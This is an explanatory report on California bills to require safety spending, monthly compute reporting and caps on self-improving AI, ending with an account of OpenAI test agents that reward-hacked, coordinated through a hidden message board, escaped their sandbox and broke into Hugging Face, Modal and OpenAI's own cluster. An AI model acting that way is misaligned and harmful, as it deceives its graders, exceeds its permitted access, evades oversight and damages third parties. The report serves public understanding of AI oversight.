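# Senator Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act in California

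## What the bill is about and how California makes AI law

The Frontier AI Safety Act is a proposed California law that would require the largest developers of artificial intelligence to devote a set percentage of their research to safety, publish what they spend, and let an outside body verify the figures. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator, announced it in October 2026 (the October proposal). On December 7, 2026, Becker and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (the December bill), which also has not become law. It would impose similar duties and add limits on AI that improves itself.

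Becker lives in Menlo Park, in Silicon Valley, and represents Senate District 13. The official biography accompanying California Senate Democrats' *Senator Becker Condemns PG&E for Delaying Investments Across the State* describes the district as most of San Mateo County and the northern part of Santa Clara County, and devotes more space to clean energy than to AI. According to Ballotpedia's *Josh Becker*, he has law and business degrees from Stanford, once ran the legal technology company Lex Machina, and won re-election in 2024 to a term that ends on December 4, 2028. He has worked on AI legislation before. The San Mateo Daily Journal mentions the state's AI transparency act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated material, and a later Becker bill on deepfakes, SB 1142.

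California can set rules for AI products that people use in Lagos and Seoul, partly because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that Bonta gave the industry's location as the reason California should lead. The other reason is that a developer trains one model and serves it to customers everywhere, so a duty that attaches to the training or the research budget covers that model wherever the customer lives.

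Other states also copy California's laws, and Becker has said that California, as a large state and a technology hub, can set standards for others. His office summarizes this view in *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls*. Some evidence supports it. New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choices California makes in carrying out its law affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

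### Models, compute and two kinds of research

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because "most capable" is hard to enforce in court, legislators have instead used the amount of arithmetic that went into training. California's existing disclosure law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), according to a California Legislature analysis of that bill. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months, so only rich companies reach it. A company that trains frontier models is a frontier developer, and each law sets its own threshold.

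In AI, "compute" means the computing power a company uses to train a model, test it or run it for customers. It is the scarce input. If a company uses a cluster of chips all night to train a stronger model, it cannot use that cluster to test the current one that night. This is why legislators who care about priorities have become interested in what companies use their compute for.

Safety research aims to make AI systems controllable, predictable and hard to misuse, while capabilities research aims to make them able to do more. For a model that writes software on its own, training it to finish week-long jobs instead of day-long ones is capabilities research, and building a monitor to catch it using passwords that nobody gave it is safety research. Much work fits both definitions. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it both safer and a better product,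 and a company that has to report a percentage would have an obvious reason to count that work as safety research.

A developer's safety share, meaning the fraction of its research money, staff or compute that goes to safety, also depends on which of these is counted. If 100 of a developer's 1,000 researchers work on safety and use 2,000 of its 100,000 chips, its safety share is 10 percent by staff and 2 percent by compute. A law that sets a share therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

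Like Becker, other legislators think safety work has fallen behind. In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading companies for a voluntary, independently verified agreement to pace the development of stronger models until safety research catches up. A statutory share would require companies to address the same imbalance, but it would not by itself slow development, because a company could comply by adding safety staff and leaving its capabilities work unchanged.

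### Self-improvement and the scale of the danger

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the work of building more capable successors, which then do the same. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can. He reasoned that those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. For example, a model might invent a new training method and use it to produce a successor, which would repeat the process with no engineer choosing the next step.

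Salvaggio, who is skeptical of the whole notion, reports two figures that bear on how close companies are to that. By May 2026, Claude had written 80 percent of the code that Anthropic, the company that makes it, merged into its own software. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen about as much in one year as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful.

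These figures show that AI speeds up AI development, but they don't show a closed loop, since a company whose engineers choose the experiments while a model writes the code is still some way short of Good's machine. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, Jackson considers where routine development ends and recursive self-improvement starts. Any law that limits self-improvement needs to define that boundary, because inspectors would have to classify real projects as one or the other.

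Much of this activity takes place before a model is released. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. For example, a company might give a new model to its engineers in March and release it to customers in June. In the meantime, the engineers could use it to write the training code for the next model. A rule that applies only from release would miss those three months, which may matter most for self-improvement.

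According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. For example, the definition would cover a foreseeable and material risk that a model helps an amateur make a nerve agent that kills 60 people.

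Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The usual example is a set of AI systems that copy themselves beyond their developer's reach and that nobody can ever shut down. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), signed by experts and issued during the UN General Assembly in September, refers to this kind of case when it says that researchers have warned for over a decade that advanced AI could escape human control. Such an event would pass the 50-person line in SB 53. But the bill's words "single incident" fit a sudden disaster much better than a gradual loss of control, which might not injure anyone on any given day. A legislator who worries about gradual loss of control therefore has a reason to regulate the research process as well as its accidents.

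### From announcement to signature

October of an even-numbered year is one of the worst times to announce a California bill meant to pass soon. The Legislature works in two-year sessions, and the 2025–26 session was almost over. According to the California Legislature's *2026 Legislative Calendar* (2026), members had until February 20 to introduce bills and until August 31 to pass them, after which the final recess began. Governor Gavin Newsom had until September 30 to sign or veto those that passed. The session ended at midnight on November 30.

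The next one opened at noon on December 7. The state constitution fixes that day as the first Monday of December in each even-numbered year, as California Globe's *California's Legislative Calendar* notes. It is mostly ceremonial: new members take the oath and the houses choose their leaders. But members can also begin to introduce bills, as Zavala (2026), in *What to expect in next week's new legislative session in Sacramento*, pointed out the week before. So in October Becker could describe a bill but had no session in which to introduce it, and he did so on the first day he could. (His office put the date December 4 on its notice, Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. No session existed on that Friday, so the notice can only mark the announcement.)

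Under the state constitution, a committee can't act on a new bill until 30 days after it is introduced, unless three-quarters of the house waives the rule, so the first possible hearing is in January 2027. The Senate's Rules Committee assigns the bill to one or more policy committees, which hear witnesses and can amend it. A bill that would cost the state money then goes to a fiscal committee. The December bill should go to one because it would give new work to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the committees approve the bill, the full Senate votes on it, and an ordinary bill needs 21 of the 40 senators to pass. The process then repeats in the Assembly, where a bill needs 41 of 80 votes. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate has to agree to the changes before the bill can go to the governor.

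The governor can sign the bill, veto it, or let it become law by not acting before the veto deadline. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it almost never does.

Each of these stages has a deadline, and McCormick (2026), in *The Clock Starts Monday*, argues that the deadlines determine whether a bill passes long before the floor vote. The best guide to 2027 is the last odd-numbered year. Under the California Legislature's *2025 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2024), fiscal committees had until May 23 to send on bills from their own house, and ordinary committee meetings then stopped until June 9. The two houses agree on the final deadline for passing bills, which in odd-numbered years is usually in September, according to the California Budget Center's *State Budget Process and Legislative Process*. The governor then has about a month to act. A bill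 enacted in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, unless its text named another date.

The December bill could still pass if it missed the September deadline, because a bill from the first year of a session can carry over into the second. If the 2028 deadlines fall on the same dates as in 2026, the Senate would have until January 31 to pass the bill, and both houses would have until August 31 to finish with it. Becker's term runs to the end of that session.

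### SB 1047 and the veto

California has tried before to require more than disclosure. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, carried SB 1047 through both houses. Under the bill's central requirement, companies that build large AI models would have had to test them to make sure they don't harm people, according to Myrow's August 2024 NPR story, *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*.

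The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. From 2026 the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, and the attorney general could have sued over violations.

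Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it sorted models by size and cost and ignored how people use them. He wrote that a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

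The objection has some force against any rule that picks its targets by training compute, but it probably didn't decide the veto. Newsom sought advice from a group of experts afterward, and a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The change was mostly in what developers had to do. SB 53 requires them to disclose their safety practices, but it has no shutdown requirement, bar on release or yearly audit. Becker's call for outside verification would restore part of what was dropped.

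The next governor, Xavier Becerra, will decide on the bill. Becerra, a Democrat, takes office on January 4, 2027, according to a Los Angeles Times column summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). After the election, Miller and Kuang's *'Becerra era'* (2026) reported that he had promised to work closely with the Legislature but had offered few specifics. During the campaign, neither he nor his Republican opponent, Steve Hilton, would commit to firm AI safety policies, including two requirements that Newsom had just called for, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

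## Becker's proposal from October announcement to December bill

Becker's October proposal would have fixed by law the fraction of research that the largest developers must devote to safety. Under the December bill, developers would instead report every month how they divide their compute, and a state agency could then order them to devote a minimum amount to safety. Becker also added limits on AI that improves itself, which most of the coverage leads with.

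### Where the idea of pacing came from

Wiener and the legislators from New York and Illinois called for an industry safety pact on September 4, 2026, which they named the Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. According to *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026), developers and policymakers would negotiate a shared pace of development, and outside bodies would verify that each company kept to it. Companies would also report "misalignment incidents" using a common standard, which does not yet exist.

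All three states already have frontier AI laws, which AEI describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Those requirements do not limit how fast a company can develop AI.

The argument for a joint agreement is that competition pushes developers to cut safety testing short. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and its safety staff want three more months of testing. If four rivals release theirs in February, the developer loses customers by waiting, so its managers are tempted to shorten the tests. Managers at the other four companies reason the same way. Under an agreement that binds all five, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. But the agreement holds only if each company can trust that the others are complying, so the legislators asked for outside verification. Mills points out that companies already have internal controls, such as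 an OpenAI scoring system that triggers extra safeguards as a model approaches set levels of ability. A rival or a regulator can't easily tell from outside whether a model has reached one of those levels.

The plan's weakness was that nobody had to join. Mills wondered whether companies would negotiate or simply wait for enforcement powers that the states did not have. Senator Josh Becker's bill would create some of those powers. His notice calls it "AI pacing legislation", and the word "pacing", which the September appeal also used, is the best evidence that the appeal influenced him. The December bill kept little of the plan's negotiation. Cal OES would set the pace, although it might first have to look for alternatives with the companies.

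Mills also thought that legislators cared more about present harms than about superintelligence, and cited SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which passed the Legislature at the end of August. It would stop employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. Mills's judgment looks weaker now, because the new session opened three months later with two Senate bills on self-improving AI, one by Becker and one by Jerry McNerney, a Pleasanton Democrat who wants a temporary pause.

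### The October proposal

Little is public about the October proposal beyond its outline, which is known from secondary accounts. These give the name and main duties but do not establish what the percentage was, what would have counted as research, how large a developer had to be, or who would have checked the figures. The legislature was not in session that month, so Becker could not introduce a bill and did not yet need a finished text.

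The missing percentage matters most because, depending on its value, the requirement could be a mild disclosure rule or the heaviest AI regulation in the country. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a year on research, of which $320 million, or 8 percent, goes to safety. If the law required 5 percent, the company would have to publish the figure but change nothing else. If it required 20 percent, the company could add $480 million to its safety budget at the expense of other research, leave the safety budget alone and cut other research from $3.68 billion to $1.28 billion, or relabel some existing work as safety.

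Becker also reportedly called AI an existential risk when he announced the proposal, but that quotation has no traceable source, so his December statements are a safer guide to his views. Focal News reported that he said at the Capitol on December 7, "We need to make sure humans control AI and not AI controlling humans." The remark points toward existential risk, but it isn't a claim that extinction is likely or near. The notice on his website is milder. Its title presents the bill as a measure "to protect consumers", and its one-sentence summary is about safety keeping pace with innovation.

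Encode, an advocacy group and one of the bill's sponsors, has gone further. On September 16 it signed a letter to the US Senate that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) also signed and published. Citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, the signers concluded that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The word "plausibly" qualifies only the existential claim.

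### What the December bill would require

Early coverage gives the December bill's title but no number, and paraphrases its provisions. The fullest accounts are two Focal News articles, one published the day the bill was introduced and the other, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), the day after. The articles match on the monthly reports and the role of Cal OES but differ on several other points, one of them important.

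Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but he did not name them. Ranking companies is an unusual way to decide whom a law covers. Under SB 53, a company can check its own records to see whether it has crossed the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. Under Becker's proposal, a company's duties could lapse because a competitor overtook it, even if nothing about its own models had changed. The bill would also need to define speed, since growth in training compute, gains on benchmarks and the number of releases in a year could each produce a different five. The December 8 report does not give a number of labs and applies the reporting duty to "frontier model developers", so it is possible that a wider group would report and only five would face limits.

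Every month these developers would publish a report on their most advanced models, showing how much compute went to safety work and how much to advancing capabilities. For example, a lab might report 40 million chip-hours for March, with 2 million for safety, 22 million for capabilities and 16 million for serving customers. Safety would then account for 5 percent of all the compute, or a little over 8 percent of the compute used for research. A single report is hard to interpret, but a series would show whether a lab takes chips away from safety in the weeks before a release, which an annual average would hide.

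Because the reports would be public, employees could read them, and a safety researcher whose team had waited all month for chips would notice an implausible figure. A sudden jump in capabilities compute would also suggest to rivals that a large training run had begun. Delaying publication by a few weeks would make the reports less useful to rivals without hiding much from the state.

Independent evaluators would verify the reports. They could presumably check the total using logs of which job ran on which chips, but it is much harder to judge whether a job deserves the label "safety". Becker said the cost of the evaluations is still undecided. Who pays also matters, because an evaluator that depends on a lab for income has a reason to accept that lab's labels.

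The cap would limit the share of a company's compute that can go to recursive self-improvement, so the amount allowed would grow as the company added compute. Under a 10 percent cap, for example, a lab with 200,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for this work. If it doubled its chips in a year, it could use 40,000. To keep the amount steady, Cal OES would have to halve the cap to 5 percent.

The effect of the cap also depends heavily on whether it is a share of all compute or only of research compute. Two labs might each have 50,000 chips for research, while one also runs a popular chatbot on another 150,000 and the other serves its few customers with 10,000. A cap of 10 percent of all compute would let the first lab put 20,000 chips into self-improvement and the second only 6,000, although they do the same amount of research. A cap on research compute alone would treat them equally, but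 it would also give both a reason to describe as much of their activity as possible as research.

The two reports describe the waiting period differently. In the first, companies would have to wait before using a new model internally to train other models. In the second, Cal OES could delay all internal deployment of new frontier models. Under the narrower rule, a lab's engineers could use a new model to work on payroll software the day it was ready, but not to work on its successor's training code. The narrower rule directly targets the feedback loop, but an inspector would have to know what each engineer was asking the model to do. The broader rule is much easier to check, because an inspector would only need to know whether staff had access to the model. It would also stop safety teams from using the new model, unless the bill made an exception for them.

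The length of the wait and the level of the cap are not public. Cal OES would review both every quarter, so the length of the wait matters. With a 90-day wait, the public would see about three monthly reports before a lab could use a new model, and Cal OES would have time for a review. A two-week wait might end before any report or review. Quarterly review is fast for a regulator, and Cal OES is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, so it would need new staff who can judge whether a change in a lab's compute is routine growth or a cause for concern.

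The penalties are also unclear. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on chips could treat a small fixed fine as a fee for exceeding the cap.

### Whether the limits would apply from the start

The most important disagreement concerns timing. Focal News' report of December 7 describes the cap and the wait as duties that companies would simply face, with Cal OES adjusting them each quarter. In the report of December 8, Cal OES could step in only after a finding that AI is advancing at a pace that could threaten security or the developers' ability to control their systems. It could then do any of four things:

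- cap the research that goes into frontier models
- curb the automation of AI research by AI itself
- order developers to spend a minimum percentage of their compute on reducing risk
- make companies wait before they use a new frontier model in-house

If the bill took effect on January 1, 2028, a lab would start that year under a cap, according to the first account. According to the second, it would only have to file reports at first and might never face a cap.

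Only the wording of the bill can settle this, but the second account seems more likely to be right. It is later and more detailed, and it explains the purpose of the monthly reports, since Cal OES would need evidence before it could make a finding. Newsom's administration had recommended a similar design in November, a power to cap self-improvement that the state could use if needed. In his notice, Becker also promises "safeguards against rapidly escalating AI capabilities", which fits a power used when progress speeds up. On the other side, CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits" for the bill, and a speed limit normally applies without any finding of danger.

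Both accounts might be partly right. The bill could create the cap and the wait but leave them inactive until a finding, after which Cal OES would revise them each quarter. A reporter who heard only a short summary at a press conference could easily have missed that condition.

The second account is also puzzling because it attributes the triggering findings to "lawmakers". Legislators write findings into bills, usually as a preamble on why a law is needed. If the phrase refers to those, the power might be available from the first day. If it means that Cal OES must find that conditions set by lawmakers have been met, the power would wait for evidence. If the Legislature itself had to vote on a finding, the process could be very slow, which would be strange for a power given to an emergency agency. In odd-numbered years, members usually leave Sacramento in September and return in January,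 so a lab that began to lose control of its models in October might face no limits for three months.

The choice between a standing cap and a trigger determines who has the burden of proof. Under a standing cap, a company that wanted to exceed it would have to persuade Cal OES that its work was safe. Under a trigger, Cal OES would have to show that the danger was real, probably against companies that know far more about their own systems and can afford to challenge a finding in court. The evidence might resemble METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, which outsiders can't fully check because of Anthropic's redactions.

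### One measure or two

The December bill is probably the October proposal under a new name. Both have the same author, and both include publication and outside verification. The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research*, a newsletter previewing the new session, predicted that Becker would introduce the main bill for slowing AI development. Its keywords include "frontier ai safety act", recursive self-improvement and Cal OES, which suggests that the October name was still in use just before December 7 for a bill that already had the December contents. The keywords are only a hint, because a keyword can refer to something mentioned in passing. Becker could still introduce the Frontier AI Safety Act separately, since members can normally file new bills until February.

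Whether or not they are formally the same measure, they differ in substance.

| | October proposal | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Frontier AI Safety Act | Keeping Human Control of AI Act |
| Stage | Announced between sessions | Introduced December 7, 2026 |
| Developers covered | The largest; threshold unknown | The five moving fastest, not named |
| Required safety share | A set percentage of research; figure unknown | A percentage of compute, if Cal OES orders one |
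| Publication | Spending on safety research | Monthly compute for safety and for capabilities |
| Verification | An outside body | Independent evaluators; cost undecided |
| Self-improvement | No limit known | A cap on its share of compute |
| New models inside the company | No limit known | A wait; length unknown |
| Administrator | Unknown | Cal OES, with quarterly review |

The biggest change is to the required safety share. In October it was the main duty and always applied. In December it appears only in the second of the two press accounts, as one of the measures Cal OES could order after a finding. A developer that put 1 percent of its compute into safety could therefore comply with the bill for years, provided it reported that figure accurately.

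In exchange, Becker got a bill that appears to use compute as its measure, whereas "research" in the October proposal could have meant money, staff or chips. The December bill also caps self-improvement. Under the October proposal, a company could have met any safety percentage and still let its models build their successors as fast as they could.

### Sponsors and supporters

In Sacramento, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are the outside groups or officials who propose it, help draft it and argue for it. The sponsors of Becker's bill are Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group. An attorney general is a valuable sponsor, partly because his office already deals with the companies. Bonta said his office is investigating Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and monitoring compliance with SB 53. In November it sued OpenAI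 over models that escaped the company's control.

Bonta presents the bill as a way to address the problems underlying that suit. A lawsuit comes after the damage and has to rely on existing duties. Monthly reports and a waiting period would give the state information and some time to act before a model caused damage. But the bill addresses those problems less directly than Bonta suggests. A model can break out of a test even at a lab that devotes a great deal of compute to safety and none to self-improvement, and the bill as reported sets no standards for the tests themselves.

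Leonie Kessler, policy director at the Secure AI Project, called the bill one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Kessler worries that failing to control runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks on government, among other harms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the safety research firm Guidelight AI Standards, spoke with Becker at the Capitol. Adler argued that using AI to train new AI speeds up both the technology and its dangers. If a lab's models improve in six months as much as they used to in a year, testers have half as long to find each new problem, unless testing speeds up as well. The wait is meant to restore some of that time.

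Encode's reasons are clearest in the September letter, which concerns federal law, not Becker's bill. The signers wrote that AI companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency is limited to what the companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and closer examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The December bill follows that reasoning in its verification rule and its attention to what happens before a release. But the signers argued for outside checks and binding standards in general, and did not show that a cap on compute is the right standard.

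### Objections and replies

Companies will likely object to this bill much as the software industry objected to SB 53. In Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, described SB 53 as "an overly prescriptive and burdensome framework that risks stifling frontier model development". Lekas also thought it would do too little for safety. Becker's bill is far more prescriptive than SB 53 because it could limit research itself, so the objection about prescriptiveness applies more strongly to it.

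Supporters have a fairly good reply to objections about the reporting duty. A company that rations scarce chips among its teams must already know how many each team uses, and sorting those hours into categories once a month is little work for a company of that size. The cap is harder to defend because it is meant to slow development. Supporters have to argue that the benefits of delay outweigh its drawbacks, including the later arrival of useful products and discoveries. Some of the companies have strengthened that argument. Anthropic is among the industry leaders who have warned that self-improvement could end in humans losing control of AI, though that warning does not mean they endorse Becker's remedy.

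Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small specialized model might be as dangerous as an expensive one, also applies to Becker's bill, which is even narrower because it covers only five labs. Becker could answer that he is concerned with a different danger. A small model that helps make a poison does not need a large company behind it, but using AI to build much stronger AI takes a lot of compute, at least for now. This answer weakens as methods improve, because if a lab finds a technique that needs half as many chips for the same gain, a cap measured in chips allows twice as much self-improvement. Cal OES might not find out until the gains had appeared.

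Slowing five labs also helps companies just outside the group, which could hire frustrated researchers and catch up without a cap or a wait. If the state keeps its ranking up to date, any such company within California's reach would soon enter the group and face the same limits, so its advantage should be temporary. But California could also slow its own companies without slowing a foreign developer that does no business in the state, and no version of the bill can fix this.

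Some critics think AI regulation should be left to the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that tries to limit state regulation of AI. Senator Josh Becker, who then chaired a Senate select committee on economic development and technological innovation, said in *California State Senator Becker ‘Slams’ President Trump’s Executive Order* (2025) that such attacks "literally put lives at risk" and that both parties had rejected an earlier attempt. He had argued for state leadership before this bill existed, telling the San Mateo Daily Journal, "We have to lead. We've got the heft with our economy." Bonta said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass anything similar. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signers of the September letter asked Congress to act, but they wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed.

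Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, but for the training of frontier models, those rules may conflict less than it seems. A lab that held back a new model to comply with California's rule would not break New York's disclosure law. The rules would conflict if another state required something that California forbade.

A waiting period could also slow the safety work that the bill is supposed to protect. Researchers increasingly use AI to test and monitor AI, and the strongest model is often the best tool, but a safety team might have to wait three months to use it. This would be a problem under the broad version of the rule, but mostly not under the narrow one, which restricts only the use of a new model to train others. An exception for safety work would also help, though evaluators would have one more label to check.

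### Newsom's recommendations and Becerra's pledge

Newsom will leave office before he can sign the bill, but his administration has recommended similar measures. On September 18, he called for the requirements that Becerra and Hilton had declined to commit to. CalMatters noted that both considered AI safety important. State agencies then worked on detailed recommendations under an executive order that Newsom issued the same month. Newsom released the recommendations in Washington on November 18, nineteen days before Becker introduced his bill.

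Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) summarizes the recommendations. All AI developers would have to meet baseline safety standards. Independent testers would examine models throughout training, development and deployment, and companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents. In an emergency, the state could order a dangerous model shut down immediately. It could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

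Newsom's position has changed considerably since he vetoed SB 1047 two years ago. That bill included a yearly audit and a shutdown requirement. His administration now wants testing at every stage and wants the state to be able to order shutdowns itself. The governor's office says the reasons include dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments and the growing use of AI to build new AI. Newsom also blames the federal government for failing to act.

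Becker's bill would carry out only part of Newsom's plan. Like the plan, it would cap self-improvement and require outside verification, and it would assign the work to Cal OES, which Newsom's Government Operations Agency consulted for its recommendations. But the bill would cover only five labs, while the recommendations cover all developers, and press accounts of the bill do not mention an emergency shutdown. Newsroom America's summary of Newsom's plan does not include the bill's monthly compute reports or its wait before internal use. The Legislature could combine the two in one law or treat them as competing proposals.

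The praise for the recommendations should be discounted somewhat, because Newsroom America compiled its account from two releases by the governor's office, which had no reason to include critics. The praise still shows what supporters want next. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, asked Newsom and the Legislature to put the recommendations into law immediately, and the group soon appeared as a sponsor of Becker's bill. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the powers he already had. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, praised the plan for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the published summary mentions only a power to cap it. Even a well-informed supporter therefore read the plan as stricter than its published description, and Becker's bill is also ambiguous between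 a ban and a cap.

Becerra has become more definite since the campaign. In November he promised to move quickly on AI legislation in January, starting from the work of the expert panel behind the recommendations. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety" and that trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises". He thus clearly committed to outside checking, the part of Becker's idea that has changed least since October. He did not say in those remarks whether he would sign a cap on compute or a rule that keeps a company from using its own model.

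## OpenAI's loss-of-control incidents and the claim of existential risk

Bonta's main evidence for the December bill comes from OpenAI, whose experimental models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into other organizations' systems. The incidents are strong evidence that a leading developer can lose control of its models for days without noticing, but much weaker evidence of the existential risk that Becker alludes to.

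### What the models did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have, to show the models' full ability. Many copies of each model worked as agents, which carried out tasks on their own. Each agent had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them.

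Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software, and they exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Of the tasks mentioned in the notes, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Some agents inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between July 10 and July 13, they got into its systems using login credentials exposed online and previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents ran their own code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and accessed a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

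The agents did all this for a test score. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read a public description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. Researchers call this behavior reward hacking, which means that a model gets a high score, or tries to, in a way its developers did not intend.

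One agent noted that Hugging Face was outside its task and paused, but continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others left the message board, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". OpenAI takes the refusals as a sign that some ethical limits held, but they offer modest reassurance because the attack needed only the agents that went along.

Besides attacking Hugging Face, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and stored stolen material in an account on a service that OpenAI has not named. They also attacked OpenAI itself, and by July 19 they had full administrator control of one of its research clusters. The company says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta adds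 similar attacks that became known later, on databases of widely used code, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

### What OpenAI knew and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue |
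| July 4–7 | The software service fails; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents are back on the internet with a new message board |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| July 19–20 | A second kind of alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents' activity before anyone outside the company was hurt. The clearest was the June alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with that failure. In early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand the significance of the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer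 to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Bonta and OpenAI differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own claim, it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI credits its own alert of July 19, after which its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and called Hugging Face. On either account, Hugging Face had detected and ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

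Outsiders have checked only part of OpenAI's account. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the agents' behavior during the attack, but not the warnings in May and June or the week in which OpenAI failed to notice it, which raise questions about the company's own conduct.

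### The 79 other incidents

According to Focal News, Bonta said when he introduced the bill that OpenAI had since acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. Adding the Hugging Face incident makes 80. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report with the same total. The complaint's wording is "over 80 times during testing", so the state may be counting slightly differently.

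The public knows little about most of the 79 incidents. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). All six involved unreleased models. The models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). A month later, the company disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Even if all ten belong to the 79, the other 69 could be anything from a model opening a forbidden web page to a serious theft.

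OpenAI's review after the breach covered millions of test and training runs, so failures like these may be very rare per run. But a company that does millions of runs will still have rare failures regularly, and the Hugging Face breach shows how much one of them can do.

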